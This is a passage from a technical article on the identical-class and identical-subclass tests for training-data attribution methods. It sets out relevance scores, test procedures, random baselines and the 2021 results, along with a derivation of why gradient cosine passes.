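# Identical-class and identical-subclass tests for training-data attribution

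## What attribution methods score, and what counts as a similar example

Training-data attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by pointing to examples in its training data. They score every training example for its relevance to the prediction, and the highest-scoring examples serve as the explanation. The identical-class test and the identical-subclass test are two simple checks on these methods, and both use only the highest-scoring example. A method passes the identical-class test when that example belongs to the class the model predicted. It passes the identical-subclass test when that example shares a finer class with the test example, such as "cat" within "animal", even though the model trained only on the coarser labels.

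When an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", an attribution method explains the label by returning a training photograph, perhaps of a tabby on a sofa. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced both tests, treats this explanation as an argument from precedent: the image is a cat because similar images in the training data were cats. A photograph of a dog on the same sofa would not support that argument, even if the label "cat" were correct. What counts as similar differs a good deal between methods.

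Most current definitions of attribution are based on influence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as tracing a prediction back to the training examples that most influenced it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) defines it more formally as a function that takes a test input and a training set and returns one real number per training example. *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) lists influence, importance, representer value and similarity as names for this number. "Relevance score" covers them all. The field has also spread well beyond image classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts a technique that matches a language model's output word for word against its training text as attribution.

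### Training set, loss and gradient

A training set is a list of $N$ examples, each a pair $z = (x, y)$ of an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and a class $y$, such as "cat". A classifier has adjustable numbers called parameters, written as $\theta$. For each input, it computes a probability $p(y \mid x; \theta)$ for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

The loss measures how badly the classifier does on one example. Hanawa and colleagues use cross entropy, the standard loss for classification, $\ell(z; \theta) = -\log p(y \mid x; \theta)$. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training searches for parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss over the training set small.

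The gradient of the loss, $g_z = \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \hat\theta)$, has one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as that parameter increases. The small convolutional network that Hanawa and colleagues used has about 12,000 parameters, so each example's gradient has about 12,000 entries. A training step on an example moves the parameters a short distance in the direction opposite to that example's gradient.

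A relevance score $R(z_{\text{test}}, z_{\text{train}})$ is a number for a pair made up of a test example and a training example, and the top-scored example is the training example with the highest score. A new photograph has no label, so the method pairs it with the predicted class, $z_{\text{test}} = (x_{\text{test}}, \hat y_{\text{test}})$, and computes the loss and gradient from that pair. The explanation therefore concerns the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct.

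### The scores

Hanawa and colleagues compared fourteen scores. Nine combine one of three comparisons (distance, cosine, dot product) with one of three vectors $\phi(z)$ that describe an example. The other five compare loss gradients. In the table, $z$ is the test example and $z'$ is the training example. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. $I$ is the Fisher information matrix, a related matrix that summarizes how the predicted probabilities respond to changes in the parameters.

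| Score | Formula | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $-\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2$ | The two vectors lie close together |
| Cosine | $\cos(\phi(z), \phi(z'))$ | The two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths |
| Dot product | $\langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle$ | The vectors roughly agree in direction, and at least one may be long |
| Influence function | $\langle g_z, H^{-1} g_{z'} \rangle$ | Removing $z'$ from training would raise the loss on $z$ |
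| Relative influence | $\cos(H^{-1/2} g_z, H^{-1/2} g_{z'})$ | Reweighting $z'$ changes the loss on $z$ a lot for a given overall change in the model |
| Fisher kernel | $\langle g_z, I^{-1} g_{z'} \rangle$ | Small parameter changes affect the fit of both examples alike |
| Gradient dot product | $\langle g_z, g_{z'} \rangle$ | A training step on $z'$ lowers the loss on $z$ |
| Gradient cosine | $\cos(g_z, g_{z'})$ | The same direction of change lowers both losses, whatever the gradients' lengths |

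The measures in the first three rows can give different results even for two-dimensional vectors. Suppose the test example has the vector $(2, 0)$ and three training examples have the vectors $(2, 1)$, $(5, 0)$ and $(6, 6)$. By distance, $(2, 1)$ is the most similar because it is one unit away. By cosine, $(5, 0)$ is the most similar because it points in the same direction. By dot product, $(6, 6)$ is the most similar, with a value of 12 compared with 10 for $(5, 0)$ and 4 for $(2, 1)$, because its length outweighs its worse direction.

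The simplest choice of vector is the raw input $x$, which requires no model. Hanawa and colleagues include it as a naive baseline. It reflects content poorly, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change the distance a lot while a person hardly notices. The other two choices are hidden representations. A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer turns its input into a vector of activations. The vector $h^{\text{last}}$ comes from the last hidden layer, just before the output, and $h^{\text{all}}$ joins the activations of all hidden layers end to end.

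The choice of layer is somewhat arbitrary, and so is the weight each layer gets when several are combined. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019) uses gradients to avoid these choices. It defines two inputs as similar if a training step that changes the output for one would also change the output for the other. In a network without shared weights, the dot product of the two output gradients equals a dot product over all activations, with each activation weighted by its effect on the output. The network's parameters therefore determine the weights that a tester would otherwise have to choose.

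#### Gradient dot product and gradient cosine

The gradient dot product in the table uses gradients of the loss. A training step of size $\eta$ on $z'$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g_{z'}$, which to first order lowers the loss on the test example by $\eta \langle g_z, g_{z'} \rangle$. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) derives this and introduces TracIn, which adds up these drops over every training step at which the example occurred. The score in the tests keeps only the term for the finished model. A positive value means that learning from the training example helps with the prediction, and a negative value means that it hurts. The gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it lies between −1 and 1.

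Hanawa and colleagues credit both scores to Charpiat and colleagues, among others. This attribution is slightly imprecise, because Charpiat and colleagues argue against including the loss in a similarity measure. They point out that doing so ties the measure to the training criterion, and that with noisy labels the loss gradient at the output points in random directions once training has converged. Including the loss matters in practice for the class tests because a loss gradient depends on the example's label, while a hidden representation does not. Two copies of the same photograph, one labelled "cat" and the other "dog", have identical hidden representations but different loss gradients.

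#### Influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this score from robust statistics into deep learning. They ask how the prediction would differ if one training example $z'$ had been absent. To avoid retraining, they increase the weight of $z'$ in the average loss by a small $\epsilon$ and calculate how the best parameters shift. The rate of that shift is $-H^{-1} g_{z'}$. Removing the example changes its weight by $-1/N$, so the parameters move by about $\tfrac{1}{N} H^{-1} g_{z'}$ and the loss on the test example rises by about $\tfrac{1}{N} \langle g_z, H^{-1} g_{z'} \rangle$. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every training example, so it does not affect the ranking.

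This differs from the gradient dot product because it includes the Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal. In a direction where the average loss is nearly flat, the other examples resist little, so removing one example can move the parameters far.

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that the parameters are at its exact minimum, which is not true of deep networks. For logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. The other difficulty is the computation needed to invert $H$, which has 144 million entries for a model with 12,000 parameters and nearly five trillion for MobileNetV2, which has 2.2 million parameters. Hanawa and colleagues left the influence function and the Fisher kernel out of their runs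 on MobileNetV2, the largest network in their study, because the inversion took too long even with a standard approximation.

Implementations differ in whether a positive score marks a helpful or a harmful example, so the sign is worth checking before using one off the shelf. Koh and Liang define influence as the change in test loss when an example gains weight, so helpful examples have negative values. Zhu and Cangelosi follow them. Hanawa and colleagues flip the sign so that the largest score marks the most helpful example. Papers still differed in 2026. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) counts positive scores as helpful, while *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) counts negative ones. With the wrong sign, a tester would score the most harmful example instead of the most helpful. Ranking by absolute value,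 which is common when people speak of the "most influential" examples, mixes helpful and harmful examples.

#### Relative influence and the Fisher kernel

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) modifies the influence function because the original tends to return the same unusual, high-loss examples for many different predictions. It limits how much the model may change overall and looks for the training example whose reweighting changes the test loss most within that limit. The limit can be on the movement of the parameters or on the expected squared change in loss. Hanawa and colleagues use the second version, which in practice divides the influence of $z'$ on the test example by the square root of the influence of $z'$ on itself. This gives the same ranking as the cosine in the table.

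The Fisher kernel comes from *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018). It treats two examples as similar if slight changes to the fitted parameters affect the model's fit to each in a similar way. Its formula looks like the influence function with $I$ in place of $H$, and Barshan and colleagues note that the influence function can be written in exactly this form for cross-entropy loss. Replacing $I$ with the identity matrix, as people often do to save computation, turns the Fisher kernel into the gradient dot product.

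### Resemblance and removal

Someone who asks for the most relevant training example may want the one that the model represents most similarly to the test example, or the one whose removal from the training set would change the prediction most.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) measures only similarity, as it states under the heading "Similarity not causation". Its method ranks training data by closeness in the model's own encoder and does not predict what would happen after retraining. Measuring causal effect is the older approach in attribution research. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) describes its canonical formulation, which is to remove a training example, retrain, and measure how the prediction changes. Doing this for each of the 5,000 training images that Hanawa and colleagues drew from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, would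 mean training 5,000 more models. Bareeva and colleagues add that in practical deep learning the random variation between training runs dominates the result.

"Removal" can mean more than one thing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence has a definite value only after someone chooses which behaviour of the model to measure, what to do to the training example, and how the model then adapts. On their account, the gradient dot product and the influence function both measure the loss on the test example and differ mainly in how the model adapts. The gradient dot product lets the model take a single step, while the influence function lets it settle into a new optimum nearby. In an experiment with logistic regression on images of clothing, the two kinds of adaptation produced nearly uncorrelated rankings. So two methods can rank different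 training examples highest without either being wrong.

They also show that a similarity score has a limited causal interpretation. If the hidden representations are held fixed and a linear output on top of them takes one training step that raises its value for a training example, regardless of that example's label, its value for the test example rises in exact proportion to the dot product of the two representations. Nobody trains a classifier that way, so the result provides little evidence about where a real prediction came from, but it shows that a dot product of hidden representations leaves out the label and the training loss.

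Gradient scores can be read as a measure of resemblance, as Charpiat and colleagues do, or as an estimate of a training effect, as TracIn does. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) finds the same ambiguity in how people interpret explanations. A person who sees an influential training example may take it as a related case or as a claim about what the model would have done without it. These readings can conflict. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* observes that a training example may get a negative score because the model represents it much like the test example but its label is a different class. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* reports that the examples that help a prediction most are not necessarily the most similar ones.

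### Faithfulness, plausibility and the origin of the tests

Hanawa, Yokoi, Hara and Inui posted their paper in 2020 and published it in 2021 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They studied which relevance score works best for explanations that show a user a similar training example. Their candidates included the influence function and its relatives, although Koh and Liang had designed the influence function to estimate the effect of removing a training example.

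They judged the scores by two standards from the wider literature on explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces the people who read it. An explanation can have one without the other. A search over raw pixels might find a cat in the same pose as the cat in the test photograph, and a user might find this entirely convincing even though the search did not use the model. A mislabelled photograph may have had a large effect on the prediction and still seem absurd to the user.

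No standard test existed for either quality, and Hanawa and colleagues set minimal requirements rather than trying to measure the qualities directly. A score that violates any of these requirements is unfit for this kind of explanation. For faithfulness, they borrowed a check that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018 for another type of explanation. The check compares the ranking of training examples under the trained model with the ranking under a randomly initialised one. The two rankings should have little in common, because a score that yields nearly the same ranking both times depends little on what the model learned. The identical-class and identical-subclass tests were new, and both concern plausibility.

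Hanawa and colleagues defend the class tests by pointing to how people react to apparent errors. They cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Hanawa and colleagues reason that if a system justifies the label "cat" with a picture of a dog, users will conclude that the model is wrong and start to ignore it, even when its predictions are accurate. Applying the 2015 study to training examples is their own inference, since neither class test involves human judges.

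Hanawa and colleagues also treat the stricter identical-subclass test as a requirement, although the argument for it is weaker. Suppose a model sorts pictures into animals and vehicles and justifies "animal" for a cat with a picture of a frog. They acknowledge that some users would accept this because both creatures have eyes, but others would group animals differently and find the frog baffling. An example from the same subclass, such as another cat, is meant to satisfy users however they group animals.

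## How to run and score the identical-class test

Hanawa and colleagues write the condition for passing the identical-class test as

$$\underset{z=(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}{\arg\max}\; R(z_{\text{test}}, z) = (\bar x, \bar y) \;\Longrightarrow\; \bar y = \hat y_{\text{test}},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $\bar y$ is the label of the top-scored training example and $\hat y_{\text{test}}$ is the predicted class. The label $\bar y$ is the one in the training data, even if the trained model would classify $\bar x$ differently. Nothing below first place affects the result, although Hanawa and colleagues also define a stricter version in which the whole top ten must match.

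### Procedure

1. Train a classifier and keep the examples it trained on.
2. Draw test examples at random from data outside the training set, including examples that the model gets wrong.
3. Run the model on each test example and record the predicted class.
4. Compute the relevance score of every training example for every test example.
5. For each test example, take the training example with the highest score.
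6. Compare its label with the predicted class. A match is a pass.
7. Divide the number of passes by the number of test examples. This is the success rate.

Step 4 takes most of the computation. With 500 test examples and 5,000 training examples, it produces 2.5 million scores. For gradient scores, a tester can compute each training gradient once and reuse it for every test example. Five thousand gradients of a 12,000-parameter model fill about 240 megabytes in single precision, but those of MobileNetV2 would fill about 44 gigabytes. Random projection reduces the storage. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) compresses each gradient of its image classifiers to 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving dot products.

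### Why the test uses the predicted class

The test compares the training example's class with the class the model predicted, not the true class, because the example is supposed to justify the prediction. A press release about the study, Tohoku University's *説明可能な AI は本当に適切な根拠を示せているのか* (2021), describes a bird classifier that labels a photograph "lapwing". A user who does not know the bird learns little from the label alone, but another picture of a lapwing gives them something to compare with the photograph. If the bird is actually a plover, the training example must still be a lapwing to pass the test, and the user may notice that the two birds look different.

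Misclassified examples therefore stay in the test, and a method passes on them if it returns a training example from the predicted class. Hanawa and colleagues give an example from AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The headline "ibm to hire even more new workers" belongs to the science and technology class, but the model predicted "business". Gradient cosine returned a business headline about IBM's third quarter, so it passes. Distance over all hidden layers returned a science and technology headline about a Microsoft settlement, so it fails even though it matched the true class. The influence function returned a sports story about the death of a Greek judoka, which fails because it matches neither the predicted class nor the true one.

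When a method uses loss gradients, one can easily compute the test example's loss with the true label by mistake, since most evaluation code already has that label. The method then scores training examples by their support for the true class, while step 6 checks for the predicted class. If the scores closely follow the label used, the success rate would fall to about the model's accuracy, so a match between the two is a reason to check the code.

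*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) calls scores that compare only inputs or hidden representations class-unspecific, because they rank training examples the same way whichever class the tester wants explained. With these scores, the label of the top-scored example is what a one-nearest-neighbour classifier would predict, so the test's success rate is how often that classifier agrees with the model.

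Some later versions use the test example's own label instead of its predicted class. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the test to fine-tuned language models and checks whether the top-ranked training examples share that label, such as the task the test example came from.

### Random baseline and sampling error

A success rate means little without the rate that random picking would give. If the training set has $C$ classes of equal size, a randomly picked training example has the predicted class with probability $1/C$, however the predictions are distributed. With ten such classes, the random baseline is 0.10 even if the model predicts "cat" every time.

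With unequal classes, the baseline is $\sum_c \pi_c q_c$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples labelled $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of test examples that the model predicts as $c$. Suppose 90% of the training examples belong to one of two classes and the model predicts that class 90% of the time. The baseline is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so a method with a success rate of 0.85 is only 0.03 above the baseline.

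The success rate also varies with the draw of test examples. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent test examples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 test examples and a rate of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.022, so a 95% interval extends about 0.044 either way. The standard error is smaller when the rate is near 0 or 1, falling to 0.013 at a rate of 0.9 and 0.003 at 0.996. Using 2,000 test examples, as Yolcu and colleagues did, halves the standard errors and the width of the interval.

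This formula accounts only for variation from the choice of test examples. A new training run or a different sample of training data can change the result by much more, so it is worth repeating the whole procedure. In the 2021 results, last-layer cosine had a success rate of 0.78 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across repeats, about what the formula predicts. For a small network on a table of vehicle measurements, the influence function had a rate of 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.16, about seven times the predicted value, so a single run could have given a very different rate.

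### The 2021 experiment

Hanawa and colleagues ran the test on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of measurements. They trained logistic regression on all six. They also trained a convolutional network on each image dataset, a Bi-LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions) on each text dataset, and a three-layer fully connected network on each table. Finally, they trained MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, for a total of thirteen combinations of dataset and model.

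| Dataset | What the model classifies | Classes | Training examples | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 5,500 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects in small photographs | 10 | 5,000 | 0.35 | 0.72 (MobileNetV2: 0.89) |
| TREC | Questions, by category | 6 | 2,726 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AGNews | News articles, by topic | 4 | 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
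| Vehicle | Vehicle types, from 18 features | 4 | 423 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Segment | Image content such as sky or window, from 19 features | 7 | 924 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The training sets are random subsets containing 10% of MNIST and CIFAR-10, 5% of AGNews, and half of each other dataset. In each of ten repeats, the researchers trained a model on a subset, drew 500 test examples, and scored every example in the subset.

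The CIFAR-10 experiment departs from this design. Accuracy dropped sharply when the models trained on 5,000 photographs alone, so Hanawa and colleagues first trained them on the full training set and then continued on the subset. The attribution methods ranked only the subset, so they could never return the other photographs, about 45,000, that the model had also learned from. This hardly matters for comparing labels, because the subset still holds hundreds of examples of each class, but the top-ranked photograph may not be the most relevant one in the full training set.

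The table below gives the average success rates for ten of the fourteen scores, with three individual results. "Network" means the small convolutional network.

| Score | Combinations averaged | Average | MNIST, network | CIFAR-10, network | CIFAR-10, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 13 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Last-layer cosine | 7 | 0.888 | 0.99 | 0.78 | – |
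| Last-layer distance | 7 | 0.880 | 0.99 | 0.75 | – |
| All-layer cosine | 7 | 0.871 | 0.98 | 0.71 | – |
| Relative influence | 12 | 0.779 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gradient dot product | 13 | 0.701 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Raw-input cosine | 13 | 0.669 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Raw-input distance | 13 | 0.615 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Influence function | 12 | 0.372 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fisher kernel | 12 | 0.226 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

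If the classes were balanced, random picking would have an average success rate of about 0.16 over the thirteen combinations. The Fisher kernel is not far above that, and the influence function is at chance or just below it on both CIFAR-10 models in the table. Hanawa and colleagues set no pass mark, but they concluded that only gradient cosine did well on this test and their other two. Tohoku University told the press that many of the main methods, including very popular ones, failed even these minimal requirements.

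The averages are not quite comparable because they cover different combinations. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the hidden-representation scores average only the seven neural networks. The gradient dot product's score averages all thirteen combinations, and logistic regression raises it. The method averages 0.90 on the six logistic regressions but only 0.53 on the seven networks, where last-layer cosine averages 0.89. The influence function similarly drops from 0.53 on logistic regression to 0.21 on the six networks for which the researchers computed it. Both methods therefore did considerably worse on neural networks than their overall averages suggest, while gradient cosine stayed at 0.99.

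The raw-input rows help check how hard the test is. Comparing pixels, without using the model, gives a success rate of 0.93 or 0.94 on MNIST because two images of the same digit tend to overlap. On CIFAR-10, where the same object can appear in any position and colour, the rate falls below 0.30. MNIST results are therefore weak evidence of how well a method uses the model.

### Why gradient cosine almost always passes

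Hanawa and colleagues explain the success of gradient cosine with softmax regression, which is logistic regression for several classes. The model multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per class, and the softmax function $\sigma$ turns the results into probabilities $p = \sigma(Wx)$. Write $e_y$ for the one-hot label, a vector with 1 in the position of class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The residual is the difference between the predicted probabilities and this label:

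$$r = p - e_y.$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the row of $W$ for class $c$ is $r_c\,x$. The full gradient is therefore a copy of the input for each class, scaled by that class's entry in the residual. For two examples with residuals $r, r'$ and inputs $x, x'$, the dot product of the gradients is

$$\sum_c \langle r_c x,\; r'_c x' \rangle = \sum_c r_c r'_c \langle x, x' \rangle = \langle r, r' \rangle \langle x, x' \rangle.$$

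The lengths of the gradients factor in the same way, into $\lVert r \rVert \lVert x \rVert$ and $\lVert r' \rVert \lVert x' \rVert$. Dividing by them gives

$$\cos(g_z, g_{z'}) = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x').$$

The first factor compares the model's errors, and the second compares the inputs. The first depends heavily on the labels, because a residual is negative or zero at the label's position and positive or zero everywhere else.

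#### A worked example

In an example with three classes, cat, dog and frog, the model gives a test image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so it predicts "cat". With the predicted class as the label, the image's residual is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. A training image labelled "cat", with probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), has the residual $(-0.1, 0.05, 0.05)$. The residuals have a dot product of $0.03 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.045$ and lengths of about 0.374 and 0.122, so their cosine is about 0.98.

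A training image labelled "dog", with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), has residual $(0.2, -0.3, 0.1)$. The dot product of this residual with the test residual is $-0.06 - 0.06 + 0.01 = -0.11$, and the cosine is about −0.79.

Similar inputs cannot make up for this. If the dog photograph closely resembles the test photograph, with an input cosine of 0.95, it scores about −0.75. A cat photograph with an input cosine of 0.3 scores about 0.29 and ranks higher.

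#### How strong the effect is

Hanawa and colleagues conclude only that a positive score is more likely for a training example of the same class. But the residual factor, $\cos(r, r')$, is always at least 0.5 when the labels match and at most 0.5 when they differ.

To see this, let $t = 1 - p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to classes other than the label, and let $q$ describe how it divides that probability among them, so that the entries of $q$ add up to 1. The residual is then $-t$ at the label and $t q_c$ at every other class. When two examples have the same label, $t$ and $t'$ cancel and

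$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{1 + \langle q, q' \rangle}{\sqrt{(1 + \lVert q \rVert^2)(1 + \lVert q' \rVert^2)}}.$$

When the labels match, the numerator is at least 1. Neither $\lVert q \rVert^2$ nor $\lVert q' \rVert^2$ can exceed 1, so the denominator is at most 2 and the cosine is at least 0.5. When the labels differ, the two label positions contribute nothing positive to the dot product, so the numerator is at most $\lVert q \rVert \lVert q' \rVert$. With the same denominator, the cosine is at most 0.5.

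The cosine between residuals with different labels can reach the limit of 0.5. For example, if the model nearly mistakes both a cat and a dog for a fox, the errors are similar and the residuals have a positive cosine. But apart from exact ties, a method that ranked training examples by $\cos(r, r')$ alone would always pass the identical-class test, even if the images looked nothing alike.

Gradient cosine multiplies this by the input cosine, which weakens the guarantee. If the input features are never negative, as with unscaled pixel values, the input cosine lies between 0 and 1. An example with a different label can then score at most 0.5, so the test passes if any training example of the predicted class scores above 0.5. If the features can be negative, as they can after the common step of subtracting the mean, two negative cosines can multiply to give an example of the wrong class a high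 positive score. The chance of a pass is still very high when the training set has hundreds of examples of each class.

A method can score well on this test even when the model is inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, logistic regression on raw pixels classified only 35% of the photographs correctly, yet gradient cosine had a success rate of 1.00. For essentially all of the wrong predictions, it found a training photograph whose label matched the prediction. Raw-pixel cosine, the other factor in the formula, had a success rate of only 0.26, so almost all of gradient cosine's success came from the residuals.

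In a deep network, the formula holds exactly for the output layer's weights, with the last hidden representation in place of $x$. The other layers have more complicated gradients. Hanawa and colleagues checked the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by drawing, for each test photograph, one training photograph of the same class and one of a different class. The residual cosine also separated the same-class pairs from the different-class pairs there.

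#### Other scores that use labels

DualDA, the attribution method that Yolcu and colleagues propose, has the same advantage for a different reason. It replaces the network's output layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that depends on a limited number of training examples. A training example's score for a class is the dot product of its last-layer representation with that of the test example, multiplied by a coefficient. This coefficient is positive or zero for the example's own class and negative or zero for every other class. In ResNets, which Yolcu and colleagues used for photographs, last-layer activations are never negative, so a training example can't get a positive score for any class but its own. The formula therefore almost guaranteed DualDA's perfect success rate on Animals with Attributes 2, a set of animal photographs.

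The influence function and the gradient dot product both use the label but often fail the test, mainly because a few training examples with very large gradients dominate their rankings. Relative influence had a success rate of only 0.12 on the CIFAR-10 network, even though it corrects for gradient length.

Even gradient cosine may score poorly in some implementations. Yolcu and colleagues included it in their comparison on the animal photographs, where they report that most methods scored below 0.2. They name DualDA and some other methods as exceptions, but not gradient cosine. Rounding is one possible cause. If a network gives a training example's label a probability within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1, single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1. The negative entry of the residual then becomes zero, which removes most of the information about the label. Computing the residuals in double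 precision would show whether this has happened.

Tailor and colleagues treat the preference for same-class examples as a bias to remove. In one experiment, they delete the training examples a method ranks highest, retrain, and check whether the prediction changes. They let every method choose only from training examples of the test example's own class, citing Hanawa and colleagues for the bias. The test examples are all correctly classified, so even a random choice from this pool would pass the identical-class test.

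## How to build hidden subclasses and run the identical-subclass test

Gradient cosine can pass the identical-class test using labels alone. The identical-subclass test removes this advantage by leaving the original classes out of the labels. The tester merges the original classes into a few superclasses, trains the model only on the superclass labels, and checks whether the training examples ranked highest for a test example share its original class.

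If $s(z)$ is the subclass of example $z$, Hanawa and colleagues write the condition as

$$\underset{z\in\mathcal{D}}{\arg\max}\; R(z_{\text{test}}, z) = \bar z \;\Longrightarrow\; s(\bar z) = s(z_{\text{test}}),$$

and apply it only to test examples whose superclass the model predicts correctly. Only the tester uses $s$. The model trains without it, and the attribution method computes its scores without it.

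The first version of the paper illustrates the test with handwritten digits sorted into "odd" and "even". When a model labels a 7 "odd", any odd digit passes the identical-class test, but only another 7 passes the identical-subclass test.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a random split might put airplane, cat, frog, horse and truck in superclass A, and automobile, bird, deer, dog and ship in superclass B. A photograph of a cat then has the label A. A method that explains this label with a photograph of a truck passes the identical-class test and fails the identical-subclass test.

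### Procedure

1. Assign each original class to a superclass, and store every example's original label in a separate field.
2. Replace the labels in the training and validation data with the superclasses, and give the model one output per superclass.
3. Train the model on the merged labels only, and measure its accuracy on each superclass.
4. Run the model on examples from outside the training set, and discard those whose superclass it gets wrong.
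5. Draw the test examples at random from the rest.
6. Compute the relevance score of every training example for every test example, using the merged labels wherever a method needs a label.
7. For each test example, take the training example with the highest score and look up its original class. If it matches the test example's original class, the method passes.
8. Compute the success rate, then repeat the whole procedure with a new split.

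Giving the model only two outputs in step 2 catches the common mistake of training on the original labels. The loss cannot be computed for an original label such as 7 when the model has two outputs, so the code stops with an error. With ten outputs, training would run on the original labels without an error.

Hanawa and colleagues used as many test examples and repeats as in the identical-class test, and defined a top-ten version of this test too.

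### Why only correct predictions count

Suppose the model wrongly puts a photograph of a cat in superclass B. Every training example labelled B is an automobile, a bird, a deer, a dog or a ship, so a method that supports the prediction with one of them would fail. A method that returns a cat would pass, even though that cat is labelled A and contradicts the prediction. The test would therefore favour methods that ignore the model's prediction when it is wrong. Hanawa and colleagues give this mismatch as their reason for requiring correct predictions. The identical-class test avoids the problem because it compares the training example's label with the model's prediction.

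Including wrong predictions would also tie the success rate to the model's accuracy. A method that always returns an example from the predicted superclass could never score above that accuracy, which on the merged CIFAR-10 labels was 0.84 for the small convolutional network and 0.71 for logistic regression. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) reused the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It describes its result as the share of test samples that pass and does not mention restricting the test to correct predictions.

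The filter requires a modest number of extra photographs. To end up with 500 correct ones, a tester needs about 595 at an accuracy of 0.84 and about 704 at 0.71.

However, the filter catches only errors where the network predicts the wrong superclass. In the split above, cats and horses are both in A. If the network represents a photograph of a cat much as it represents horses, it still predicts A, and the photograph stays in the test. A method that returns a horse for it fails, even if the method describes the network accurately. With two random groups of five, any other class has a 4 in 9 chance of sharing the cat's superclass, so the filter misses nearly half of the possible confusions.

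It can also change the mix of subclasses. If the network often puts dogs in A because they look like cats, few dogs remain in the test. Reporting the success rate for each subclass as well as overall would make this visible.

### Two baselines

Suppose $K$ original classes of equal size form $m$ superclasses, and superclass $j$ contains $k_j$ of them. A training example picked at random belongs to the same subclass as the test example with probability $1/K$, which is the random baseline.

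A method can easily beat this without distinguishing any subclasses, just by favouring training examples with the right label. The superclass-only baseline is the success rate of picking at random within the correct superclass. A test example belongs to superclass $j$ with probability $k_j/K$, and the pick then matches its subclass with probability $1/k_j$. Adding up the superclasses gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{k_j}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{k_j} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{K} = \frac{m}{K}.$$

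The sizes $k_j$ cancel, so the baseline is the same however unevenly the tester splits the classes. For example, one superclass might contain three CIFAR-10 classes and the other seven. The smaller superclass supplies 30% of the test examples, and a random pick within it is right one time in three, contributing 0.10 to the baseline. The larger one supplies 70%, and a random pick within it is right one time in seven, contributing another 0.10. The total is 0.20, the same as for a five-five split.

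The table gives both baselines for some common datasets. CIFAR-100, which is related to CIFAR-10, comes with its 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses of five.

| Dataset | Original classes | Superclasses | Random baseline | Superclass-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Segment | 7 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| AGNews, Vehicle | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

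A success rate of 0.45 is therefore well above both baselines on CIFAR-10, but on AGNews it is worse than picking at random among articles with the right label.

Yolcu and colleagues give only the random baseline, 0.10 for both of their datasets, and do not say how many superclasses they formed. Without that number, some of their results are hard to interpret. For example, one method they tested scored 0.30 on MNIST, which is above the superclass-only baseline if there were two superclasses and equal to it if there were three.

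#### Unequal classes

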